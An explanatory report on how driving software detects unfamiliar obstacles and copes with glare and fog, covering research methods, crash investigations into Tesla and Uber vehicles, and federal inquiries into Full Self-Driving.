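A false-alarm rate of 2.9% is high for a car. In a one-megapixel image with 820,000 ordinary pixels, about 24,000 would be wrongly flagged, enough to fill a square of 154 by 154 pixels. Small obstacles make the problem worse. Unfamiliar objects fill 14% of the pixels in the anomaly part but only 0.12% in the obstacle part, where ordinary road fills about 39%. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a method that caught 95% of the obstacle pixels there would flag more than three ordinary pixels for every correct one.

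Scoring a method by pixels can also hide missed objects. If an image contains an elephant that fills 50,000 pixels and a metal box that fills 500, a method can miss the box entirely and still find 99% of the unfamiliar pixels. An odd road marking or a heap of wet leaves may also score as highly for unfamiliarity as a fallen exhaust pipe, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean danger.

Comparing video frames can remove some false alarms. The 2025 paper *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* argues that an unfamiliar region in one frame is likely to appear in the next ones too, so software can ignore regions that it flags only briefly. But this doesn't filter out a harmless heap of leaves, which also appears in every frame. Scoring how unfamiliar each region is need not add much delay when it reuses the output of a network that the car already runs.

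### Checking objects against a list of words

An open-vocabulary detector replaces the fixed classes with text. One network converts a region of the image into a list of numbers, and another converts a phrase such as "overturned truck" into a list of the same length. Developers train the two networks on captioned images so that matching regions and phrases get similar lists. An engineer can then add "mattress" to the detector by typing the word, without collecting pictures of mattresses. Li and colleagues used CLIP, the best-known model that matches images with text, to suggest labels for objects in the CODA dataset before people checked them.

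This makes the list of classes longer, but the system still depends on a list. If the phrases are "pedestrian", "car", "cyclist" and "mattress", a ladder will match one of them best even though none is correct. Requiring a minimum similarity can reject poor matches, but the threshold has to be strict when the list is long. If each of 1,000 phrases has a one in 100,000 chance of falsely matching a patch of empty road, about 1% of such patches will match something.

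The detector also has to pick out a region of the image before it can compare that region with any phrase. In the CODA tests, networks that proposed regions likely to contain an object, without naming the object, had an average recall of at most 10.6%. A more flexible vocabulary cannot help with objects whose regions the detector never picks out. Most of the delay comes from processing the image, because software can convert the phrases into numbers in advance.

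### Estimating which space is filled

Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into cells and estimates which of them contain something. *CGOcc* (2026) uses a common set-up that turns images from six cameras into a grid of 200 × 200 × 16 cells. Each cell is a 0.4-metre cube, so the grid covers an area of 80 by 80 metres around the car and is 6.4 metres high.

The network first extracts features from each image. Since the cameras' positions are known, software can calculate which pixel shows the centre of each cell. But each pixel corresponds to a line of cells leading away from the camera, so the network also has to estimate how far along that line the object is. It then assigns each of the 640,000 cells to one of 17 occupied classes or to free space. A sofa does not need its own class, as long as the network assigns the sofa's cells to an occupied class. Some datasets include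 a class for objects that have none of their own, such as "General Object" in the version of Waymo's data that *ODG* (2025) uses.

The training signal usually comes from lidar. The recordings used in *Dr.Occ* (2026) come from six cameras and a lidar, and the occupancy labels leave out 150 scenes that lack lidar data. A car that carries only cameras can therefore still depend on lidar for its training.

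Researchers score the grid with the same overlap measure as street-scene labels, but count cells instead of pixels. They calculate one score for all occupied cells together, and then one for each class to test whether the network names objects correctly. *ODG* averaged 35.5% across classes at 20 frames a second. Such scores look low partly because a slight error in position greatly reduces the overlap for small objects. A pedestrian may be only one cell wide, so if the network places them one cell too far to the left, the overlap is zero, although the car would still brake.

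Camera-based networks score much lower on rare classes. In *UnsOcc*, a 2026 study of an open-pit mine, five of them scored between 30% and 61% on drivable ground, but at most 8% on excavators and zero on pedestrians. Pedestrians made up only 0.007% of the cells, so learning to find them would barely reduce a network's average error. In *A Synthetic Benchmark for Collaborative 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025), camera-based networks scored between zero and 12.5% on the class "Other". These scores measure whether a network assigns the right class to each cell, so a network that scores zero may still have marked the cells as filled by something else. The results show that occupancy networks also have a long-tail problem, but not how often a car using them would hit the object.

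Cell size and range also limit occupancy prediction. A tyre lying flat is about 20 centimetres high, only half the height of a cell, and the same cell may also contain the road surface. Halving the sides of the cells would help but require eight times as many cells. The grid also ends 40 metres ahead of the car. A car that begins braking after half a second and slows at 6 m/s² can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 69 km/h or less. Motorway driving therefore needs a longer grid, but distant objects are harder to locate.

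False alarms are a problem because there are so many cells. A path 2 metres wide, 2 metres high and 40 metres long contains 2,500 of them. At 20 frames a second, an error rate of one in a million would put a false obstacle in the car's path every 20 seconds. The software can filter out false alarms by requiring several neighbouring cells to be filled for several frames, but this delays detection and may filter out the smallest real objects too. A car that relied on occupancy alone would also brake for a plastic bag, because the bag fills space just as concrete does.

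### Can a model reason about a rare scene?

Vision-language models are trained on far more varied images and text than any driving dataset contains, so they may recognise a burning vehicle or a police officer directing traffic even if their training included no driving examples of either. A vision-language-action model also outputs a path for the car. A prominent example, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), first writes a short explanation of the scene, for example that the car should move right to avoid construction barriers. A second network then starts with a random path and refines it in several steps, using the images and the explanation.

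NVIDIA compared the model with a version that produced only a path, in 75 difficult scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator built from recorded drives. The simulator generates new camera images as the car moves, so mistakes can build up. The car left the road in 17% of scenes with the path-only version and 11% with the full model. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%. NVIDIA presents this as a 25% reduction, but the difference is about one scene out of 75, and the margins of error were 3 and 2 percentage points. The distance driven between events that were the car's own fault hardly changed.

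The written explanation can also be wrong. Before the last stage of training, the model missed construction barriers in one scene and described it as ordinary traffic. Training it only to write better explanations raised the explanations' quality score from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but its driving then matched them less often. NVIDIA had to reward agreement between the explanation and the path separately, which raised the agreement score from 0.62 to 0.85.

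Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, tested from outside NVIDIA how much the explanation contributes. At each step of refining the path, they calculated the change that the newer Alpamayo 1.5 would make with the explanation and without it. They then combined the two:

change = *without* + *w* × (*with* − *without*).

A weight *w* of 0 removes the explanation, and a weight of 1 gives the original model. A car passed a scene if it stayed on the road for ten seconds and caused no collision.

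| Weight of the explanation | Scenes passed, out of 300 | Collisions that were the car's fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | 243 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 254 | 10 |
| 1 (original model) | 252 | 13 |
| Adjusted at every step | 262 | 7 |

The explanation seems to help a little, but following it less closely worked about as well. In one scene the explanation included a lane change that the road did not allow, and the original model followed it off the recorded path. Seo and Joa ran each scene only once per setting, so a difference of nine or ten scenes could be partly due to chance. The benefit may also look larger than it is because the explanation was removed from a model that had learned to rely on it.

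A much smaller model without written reasoning casts more doubt on that benefit. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only network with 68 million weights that outperformed both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. It learned from about 1,800 hours of public driving data, compared with 80,000 hours for Alpamayo 1. Because a car's current speed predicts most of its speed a moment later, a network can learn to keep going and then brake too late when the car ahead slows down. To prevent this, KE:SAI trained the network to interpret images before giving it the speed. About seven hours of the data came from AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have helped, and good results in AlpaSim do not necessarily carry over to unfamiliar objects.

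Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset tests rare situations more directly. It has 4,021 segments from eight cameras in 11 categories, including debris, special vehicles and "Spotlight", a set of especially challenging scenes. Xu and colleagues did not score plans by their distance from what the driver did, because several responses can be reasonable. Nor did they count collisions with labelled objects, which is impractical for something like a flock of birds. Instead, trained raters gave three possible paths a score from 0 to 10. A model's plan earns the full rating *r* of a path if it stays close enough to it, and otherwise

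score = *r* × 0.1^(*d* − 1),

where *d* is the distance from the path divided by the permitted distance. At 20% beyond the limit, a path rated 10 yields 6.3. The best of the three matches counts, averaged over the positions after three and five seconds, and no plan scores below 4.

The best method Xu and colleagues describe scored 7.99. *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.08, and Seo and Joa reached 8.14 with Alpamayo 1.5 and their adjusted weights. A smaller version of *DriveMA* scored 8.06 overall but 7.25 on the Spotlight scenes, which are the hardest cases. The scoring can also miss collisions with unfamiliar objects. At 40 km/h or more, a plan may differ from the rated path by up to a metre sideways after three seconds without losing points. If the rated path clears a piece of debris by 80 centimetres, a plan that runs 90 centimetres closer would hit it and could still get full marks.

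Larger models have brought only modest gains so far. Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion weights, scored 1.50 in NVIDIA's AlpaSim tests, compared with 1.37 for version 1.5, but the margins of error overlap. On NVIDIA's test of reasoning about driving scenes, it scored 0.433, while GPT-5.5, a general model, scored 0.502. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* describes these models as data-centre models that developers can use to train smaller ones for the car.

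Reasoning in words also takes time. *Alpamayo-R1* needed 99 milliseconds per plan on a workstation graphics card, including 70 for the explanation. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) likewise identifies the reasoning as the main cause of delay. Alpamayo 2 Edge, a version with 2 billion weights for the computer in the car, writes an explanation only when needed. A summary in NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) gives its delay as 160 to 190 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 4 to 5 metres. That delay is acceptable when a burning vehicle is 150 metres ahead, but can be dangerous when a wheel comes off the truck in front.

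## What have crash investigations found about misread objects and scenes?

Crash investigators examine the whole car, its driver and the road, and sometimes have a record of what the software registered in the last seconds before the crash. In the United States, two federal bodies do most of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents and names a probable cause without assigning blame. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, looks for defects across whole ranges of vehicles and can require a recall. Their cases include cars that did not detect an obstacle, one that detected a pedestrian but misclassified her, and one that recognised a hazard but did not brake. In the best-documented fatal crashes, the driver was also inattentive, and the official cause usually gives that more weight than the software's error.

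### Two trailers across the road

On a clear afternoon in May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 119 km/h near Williston, Florida. Its driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, which kept the car in its lane and at a set speed. An oncoming truck turned left across the car's path. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said glare was not a problem.

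The car had a camera and radar. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found no record that the system had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. The collision warning and automatic emergency braking were on, but neither activated. The driver's last action was to raise the set speed, nearly two minutes before the crash. The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds.

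Tesla had designed the emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane. If the camera detected an object but could not classify it as a vehicle, the car braked only if the radar detected it too. Such a rule reduces false alarms but causes more misses. Suppose the two sensors make errors independently. If each falsely detects an obstacle once in 1,000 checks, both will do so at the same time once in a million checks. But if each detects 90% of real obstacles, both will detect only 81%.

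NHTSA closed its own inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect (*Automatic vehicle control systems*, 2017). None of the manufacturers it contacted had designed their emergency braking for crossing traffic, and on a test track neither the Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to such traffic. The NTSB likewise concluded that the Tesla's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". These findings do not explain what happened inside the perception software. The images recovered from the car did not show the crash, so nobody can check whether the trailer stood out from its background, or whether the camera software detected part of it and rejected it.

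A very similar crash followed nearly three years later. At 6:17 on a March morning in 2019, shortly before twilight, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling at 111 km/h near Delray Beach, Florida, on a road without street lamps. A truck slowed at a stop sign without stopping and crossed in front of the car at about 18 km/h. The car went under the trailer without braking, and the driver died. This car had eight cameras as well as radar, and its forward camera recorded the approach.

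The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* gives Tesla's explanation that the camera software "did not consistently detect and track the truck" and that its detections never matched the radar data. Emergency braking required a match, and Tesla had again not designed it for crossing traffic or for preventing high-speed crashes. The word "consistently" suggests that the cameras may have picked up the truck in some frames. If so, the failure was partly in tracking. Tesla interpreted its own data here, and the published report contains no frame-by-frame record of detections.

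The system also had little time to react. Given the truck's speed and length and the point of impact, the front of the truck must have entered the car's lane about three seconds before the crash. The car travelled about 95 metres in that time, which is also the distance it needed to stop, assuming the half-second delay and 6 m/s² braking used in earlier examples. It could have stopped in time only by reacting as soon as the truck entered the lane, but a later reaction would still have reduced the speed of the impact.

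### Why the official cause names the drivers

In both cases, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. In Williston, Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. In Delray Beach, it detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At that speed, the car would have given its first warning only after about 25 seconds without detecting hands, or about 770 metres of travel.

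The NTSB also criticised the design, because Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention and worked on roads Tesla had not designed it for. According to the owner's manual, Autopilot was meant for roads without cross traffic, but the 8 kilometres of highway around the Delray Beach crash had 34 side roads and driveways. Tesla argued that such limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is safe to use. The NTSB replied that the car could detect what type of road it was on, so Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads.

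Tesla's argument depends on drivers noticing when the system can't handle a situation, but the NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation. A driver who has watched Autopilot follow hundreds of cars correctly has little reason to suspect that it may not respond to a trailer seen from the side. An official finding of driver inattention reflects the driver's responsibility for watching the road and doesn't rule out a serious perception failure.

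### A pedestrian whose classification kept changing

The most detailed public record of a perception failure comes from a test car with far more sensors than either Tesla. Late one evening in March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was using to develop automated driving struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road where there was no crossing. The car had a lidar, eight radars and 11 cameras, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The table, based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the software classified the woman and predicted her path.

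| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
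| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Radar first detected her, and the later classifications came from lidar. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, but those errors alone would not necessarily have been fatal. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her previously recorded positions. Suppose a tracker places someone 7 metres to the side of the car's path and, a second later, 5.6 metres to the side. It can calculate that the person is moving towards the path at 1.4 metres a second and will reach it in four more seconds. If it discards the first position, it cannot calculate the person's speed.

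When the software had no history for an object, it predicted the object's movement from its class. It assumed that an unknown object was stationary and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Neither assumption fit someone walking across the road. A simpler system that projected the recent movement of every object, regardless of class, might have predicted the collision. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed.

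At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. At 72 km/h, it needed about 43 metres to stop, assuming the same delay and braking as before. A correct prediction at that point could therefore have prevented the collision.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when it placed the "bicycle" in the car's lane. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to delay braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. Even after that second, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at about 63 km/h. Braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² from the moment it detected the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h, if the brakes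 had reached full force at once.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. In these simulations, Volvo's system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before, but Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

In-car video shows the operator looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for about five of the last six seconds. She had looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said the contributing factors were Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

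The Tempe crash is therefore poor evidence against cameras in particular. The woman becomes visible in the car's video only about two seconds before impact, although investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see much better than the footage suggests. The other sensors detected her more than three seconds earlier, but the software failed to use that time. A camera-only car could fail in the same way if its tracker depended on stable classifications. The crash also has little to do with the research on silhouettes, because the lidar software classified measured points in space, not the texture or outline of an image.

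### Stopped emergency vehicles and a misread lane

Teslas on Autopilot have hit stopped emergency vehicles as well as trailers crossing the road. In January 2018, one ran into a stationary fire engine in Culver City, California. In August 2021, after 11 crashes at emergency scenes, the regulator opened an inquiry into why they were happening.

By June 2022 the regulator had examined 16 crashes with emergency and road maintenance vehicles. The collision warning activated just before impact in most of them, and emergency braking in about half, so many of the cars detected an obstacle but too late to stop. Where video was available, a driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. The published summary does not establish why the cars responded so late. Flashing lights, a vehicle parked at an angle or a braking threshold set to avoid false alarms could each have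 caused a delay.

The regulator closed this inquiry in April 2024, after widening it to other kinds of crash and reviewing 956 reports. In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 for a software update that added stronger warnings to keep drivers attentive. The update did not directly improve the detection of stopped vehicles. Because crashes continued after the update, the regulator opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had been adequate.

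The software sometimes misreads the road itself. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. Autopilot steered a Tesla out of its lane and into the paved wedge between a motorway and an exit, where the car hit a crash attenuator, a crushable barrier that protects vehicles from the concrete behind it. Investigators attributed the steering to the system's limitations. They concluded that the driver didn't respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone.

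### Red lights, wrong lanes and railway crossings

Unlike Autopilot, Tesla's newer Full Self-Driving (FSD) software handles junctions, so it can also make mistakes there. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 people injured and no deaths. The table breaks down the reports. The crash reports are those manufacturers must file by law, and some complaints describe more than one kind of behaviour.

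| Alleged behaviour | Owners' complaints | Crash-order reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a junction against a red light, or similar failures at signals | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering or trying to enter an opposing lane or a road in the wrong direction | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

A car may run a red light because its network misses the signal, mistakes its colour, or uses a signal meant for another lane. It may also read the right signal correctly and still drive on. In at least some incidents, the car apparently stopped and then drove on while the light was red. This seems to show that the car responded to the junction, but it may have stopped because of traffic ahead.

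In December, NHTSA had not yet established a cause and asked Tesla for the information needed to distinguish between these possible causes. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which counts 62 complaints, asks for a timeline of each crash beginning 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla had to state how the system had classified the signals and markings, whether that classification was correct, whether it conflicted with map data and what the system planned to do.

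Even complete answers might not show whether Tesla's system misread a scene or responded wrongly to it. In Uber's modular system, investigators could trace a classification from the sensors to the predicted path. Tesla's end-to-end network can produce labels on request, but it may not use them to drive. If a log contains the label "red light" while the car accelerates, investigators could not tell from the log alone which error occurred.

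The regulator is also asking whether a driver could have intervened in time. In Williston, the driver had up to ten seconds to notice the truck, but some of the FSD reports describe a car moving into an opposing lane with little notice. Even an attentive driver may have less than a second to recognize and correct such an error, so failing to intervene does not necessarily mean the driver was inattentive.

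Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reported in March 2026 that the traffic-violation inquiry was still open. It was one of three federal investigations into FSD at the time. The other two covered crash reporting and driving in poor visibility.

Railway crossings became part of the same inquiry. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025), two US senators asked for a formal investigation, citing an NBC News investigation in which at least six Tesla owners described crashes or near-collisions at or near train tracks. In one Ohio case, a Tesla drove through a lowered crossing arm close to a moving train, although the warning lights had been flashing for several seconds. The regulator opened its inquiry eight days after the letter and said it would consider crossings. Its December letter to Tesla included them in the definition of the alleged defect.

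Reports continued after that. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes a driver who said in August that version 14.3.7 had failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly hit a train. Together, these accounts are good evidence that the problem has affected more than one software version. They do not establish whether the cars failed to detect the lights and barriers, or detected them but did not treat them as a reason to stop.

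### What is known about crashes in 2026

Public accounts of recent fatal crashes contain even less about perception. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. Associated Press' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) describes the car as using an automated driving feature, but TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) attributes that claim to the driver's statement to sheriff's deputies. The car's data could show whether the system was on and whether the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator.

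The evidence is firmer for a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, where a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that Tesla's data confirm that driver assistance was engaged. The headline refers to "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot" without specifying which. The difference matters because Full Self-Driving is designed to stop for signs, while basic Autopilot is not. If the car was using Autopilot, it may have worked as designed while the driver expected it to do more.

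In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified further US cases in November from partly redacted federal records. A system that was engaged did not necessarily cause the crash or even make a mistake, since another road user may have been at fault. None of these accounts of 2026 crashes includes an investigator's finding about what the car detected.

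The next table sorts the cases by type of failure. Tempe appears three times because failures at different stages can combine.

| Type of failure | Cases | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not detected, or not consistently | Williston, Delray Beach | No record of a detection in Williston; Tesla's account of its data in Delray Beach |
| Detected, but too late | Many emergency-vehicle crashes | Warnings or braking just before impact |
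| Detected but misclassified | Tempe, until 1.2 seconds before impact | Time-stamped data from the car |
| Recognised as a hazard but wrongly acted on | Tempe, the last 1.2 seconds | The same data and Uber's braking rules |
| Lane misread | Mountain View | NTSB's finding on the car's steering |
| Driver not attending | Williston, Delray Beach, Tempe, Mountain View | Steering-wheel sensors, phone data or video of the operator |
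| Cause not publicly established | FSD at red lights, in wrong lanes and at railway crossings; the 2026 crashes | Complaints, crash reports and news reports |

The table cannot show which type is most common, because the NTSB chooses which crashes to investigate and has published full reports on only a few. Failures that a driver corrected in time rarely appear in official records.

### What a video clip can prove

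Many odd misreadings become known through clips that drivers post online. Suppose a clip shows the full moon appearing on a Tesla's screen as an amber traffic light. If the clip is genuine, the software can make this mistake, but the mistake may not have affected the driving, because the driving decision may not use the labels shown on the screen. A clip may also leave out the software version, whether the system was engaged and whether the driver was pressing a pedal.

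Clips are a particularly poor guide to how often a failure happens. The number of clips is roughly

clips = *E* × *p* × *u*,

where *E* is the number of times cars meet the situation, *p* is the chance of a failure each time and *u* is the share of failures that someone records and posts. Imagine 100 clips from a billion encounters with traffic lights. If drivers post one failure in ten, the failure rate is one in a million. If they post one in 1,000, it is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The clips look the same in both cases. Their number can also rise because more people are using the system or because one clip has gone viral and prompted others to post theirs.

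Owners' complaints are also selective. Mandatory crash reports are less so, but they leave out failures that did not end in a crash. For this reason, the regulator's December letter also asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven each month with FSD engaged.

Clips can still be a reason to investigate. In October 2026, NHTSA began to review a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition included three links to video footage. According to *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026), the agency will use the review to decide whether to grant the request for an investigation. A clip is more useful if it identifies the place, because investigators can go there and check whether the failure recurs. Several of the red-light incidents took place at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA worked with the state's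 police and transport authority and concluded that the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action to address it at that junction.

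## Does the car know when its cameras cannot see well enough?

One of the federal investigations into Tesla's FSD software concerns crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. A car that detects poor visibility early can avoid such a crash by slowing down or alerting its driver. The danger is greatest when the images get worse and the software does not adjust.

### What glare, fog, dust, rain and dirt do to an image

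When the sun shines into a camera, some pixels collect so much light that they reach their maximum value, and the differences between them disappear. Light also scatters off the glass and inside the lens, which spreads a veil of brightness over the image. Suppose a pedestrian has a brightness of 20 and the road behind them 100, so the pedestrian is 80% darker. A veil of 400 raises these values to 420 and 500, and the pedestrian is now only 16% darker. Ordinary backlight leaves a silhouette with a clear outline, but a veil weakens the outline too. The veil affects a car 10 metres away as much as one 100 metres away.

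Fog obscures distant objects more than near ones. Its droplets scatter light from an object away from the camera and scatter daylight from elsewhere toward it. Dust has much the same effect but forms uneven clouds, so a truck on a dry track can disappear in air that was clear a second earlier.

Raindrops in the air dim distant objects, while drops on the windscreen bend the light and blur patches of the image until the wipers remove them. Dirt on the glass is too close to the lens to be in focus, so it appears as a soft smudge over the same pixels in every frame. Software can find it fairly easily, because a patch that stays the same while the car moves is probably on the glass.

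NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) separates conditions that a car can overcome from those it cannot. Wipers may deal with general rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure adjustments with some bright lights. The investigation covers the remaining conditions, such as airborne dust or glare that stops the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead.

### How much contrast fog removes

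Each metre of uniform fog removes the same fraction of the light that is left, so an object's contrast against the horizon falls exponentially:

*C* = *C*₀ · exp(−σ*d*),

where *C*₀ is the contrast in clear air, *d* is the distance in metres and σ measures how dense the fog is. By the traditional definition, visibility is the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. If visibility is 200 metres, exp(−200σ) = 0.02, which gives σ = 3.91/200 = 0.0196 per metre. At 78 metres, the distance a car needs to stop from 100 km/h, the remaining share is exp(−0.0196 × 78) = 0.22, or about 22%. A newer definition of visibility uses a threshold of 5% instead of 2%, and with that definition the answer would be 31%.

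Suppose the fog has a brightness of 100 and a pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 10. At 78 metres, the coat appears as 0.22 × 10 + 0.78 × 100 = 80, still 20% darker than the fog. A pale grey car with a brightness of 90 appears as 98, only 2% darker than the fog, so it is almost invisible. Brightness differences within the coat shrink by the same factor, so its outline can still be detected after its folds and seams have disappeared.

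The next table gives the share of contrast that remains at the stopping distances for three speeds.

| Visibility | 23 m (50 km/h) | 78 m (100 km/h) | 127 m (130 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 84% | 54% | 37% |
| 200 m | 64% | 22% | 8% |
| 100 m | 41% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 50 m | 17% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

Slowing down therefore helps a lot. With 100 metres of visibility, slowing from 100 to 50 km/h increases the contrast at the car's stopping distance from 5% to 41%. The formula also works for a dust cloud if *d* is the thickness of the cloud. Ten metres of dust with σ = 0.3 leaves 5% of the contrast of whatever is behind it. The formula is less accurate at night, because the car's headlights light up the fog.

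### Why a network can be confident about a road it cannot see

A detector gives confidence scores only for the boxes it draws, so a planner that receives only those boxes cannot tell a lane with an undetected car from an empty lane. An end-to-end network can make a similar mistake if most of the featureless grey images in its training data were taken when the road was clear.

Engineers call a network calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

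P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*.

If a detector is well calibrated, 90% of the boxes it gives a confidence of 0.9 contain a real object. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the image classifiers of the time were often overconfident. Dividing all the raw scores by a single number before applying softmax corrected much of the error, but that number is chosen using a particular set of images. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that calibration got worse as they blurred or otherwise corrupted the test images, and that a correction chosen on clean images did not prevent this.

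An overall calibration score can hide overconfidence in poor visibility. Suppose a detector draws 100,000 boxes, each with a confidence of 0.9. It draws 99,000 in clear weather, where 90% are correct, and 1,000 in fog, where only 60% are correct. Overall, 89.7% of the boxes are correct, so the detector seems almost perfectly calibrated, although its confidence in fog is 30 percentage points too high.

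Even a perfectly calibrated network could be dangerous. If the next 80 metres of a motorway lane are empty 90% of the time and fog hides everything, the correct probability of an empty lane is 90%. The remaining 10% chance of a hidden car is far too high for driving at 110 km/h. A clear view of bare tarmac might justify a probability of 99.99%, but software that labels both cases "empty" loses the difference. A more cautious design would treat the lane as clear only as far as the network can detect the road surface, but the car would then sometimes slow for wet or shiny patches.

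### Software that checks the cameras' view

Degradation detection is software that checks whether the cameras can see well enough and warns the driver or the system if they can't. A simple version measures properties of the image, such as the share of pixels at their maximum value or the sharpness of edges. Developers can also train a classifier on labelled footage of fog and glare. In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for the training set sizes and classification thresholds of two Tesla components, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", which suggests that both are trained classifiers.

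False alarms can outnumber correct warnings because visibility is good most of the time. Suppose visibility is poor in 100 of every 20,000 minutes of driving. Software that catches 95% of the poor minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others would produce 95 correct warnings and 199 false ones. NHTSA asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes increased misses.

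A correct warning can also come too late. The letter breaks the delay into steps: the fog or glare comes into view, the system recognises it, decides whether to stay engaged, alerts the driver and possibly disengages. If recognising the problem, deciding what to do and alerting the driver each took half a second, a car at 110 km/h would travel 46 metres before the driver learned of the problem.

Some of Tesla's feedback arrives only after the drive. Tessie's *Version 2025.2.8.3*, a copy of Tesla's release notes, describes a notification that appears at the end of a drive if the software detected poor camera visibility. The notification can prompt an owner to clean a camera, but it does not help a driver heading into low sun.

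### What the federal investigation has found

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after four reports of crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of reduced visibility. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 there were nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. This stage is required before a recall, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), which cites Reuters, but a recall may not follow.

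In 2024, the alleged defect was a failure to detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. The allegation is now more specifically that the degradation detection system fails to recognize when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver appropriately. Tesla could therefore address it with earlier warnings, even if its cameras saw no better in fog.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which the system warned late or did not recognize the problem. In each of these, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". It is unclear from the published summary whether these crashes are among the nine, but they are strong evidence that the software can fail to detect both a vehicle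 and the conditions impairing its cameras in the same crash.

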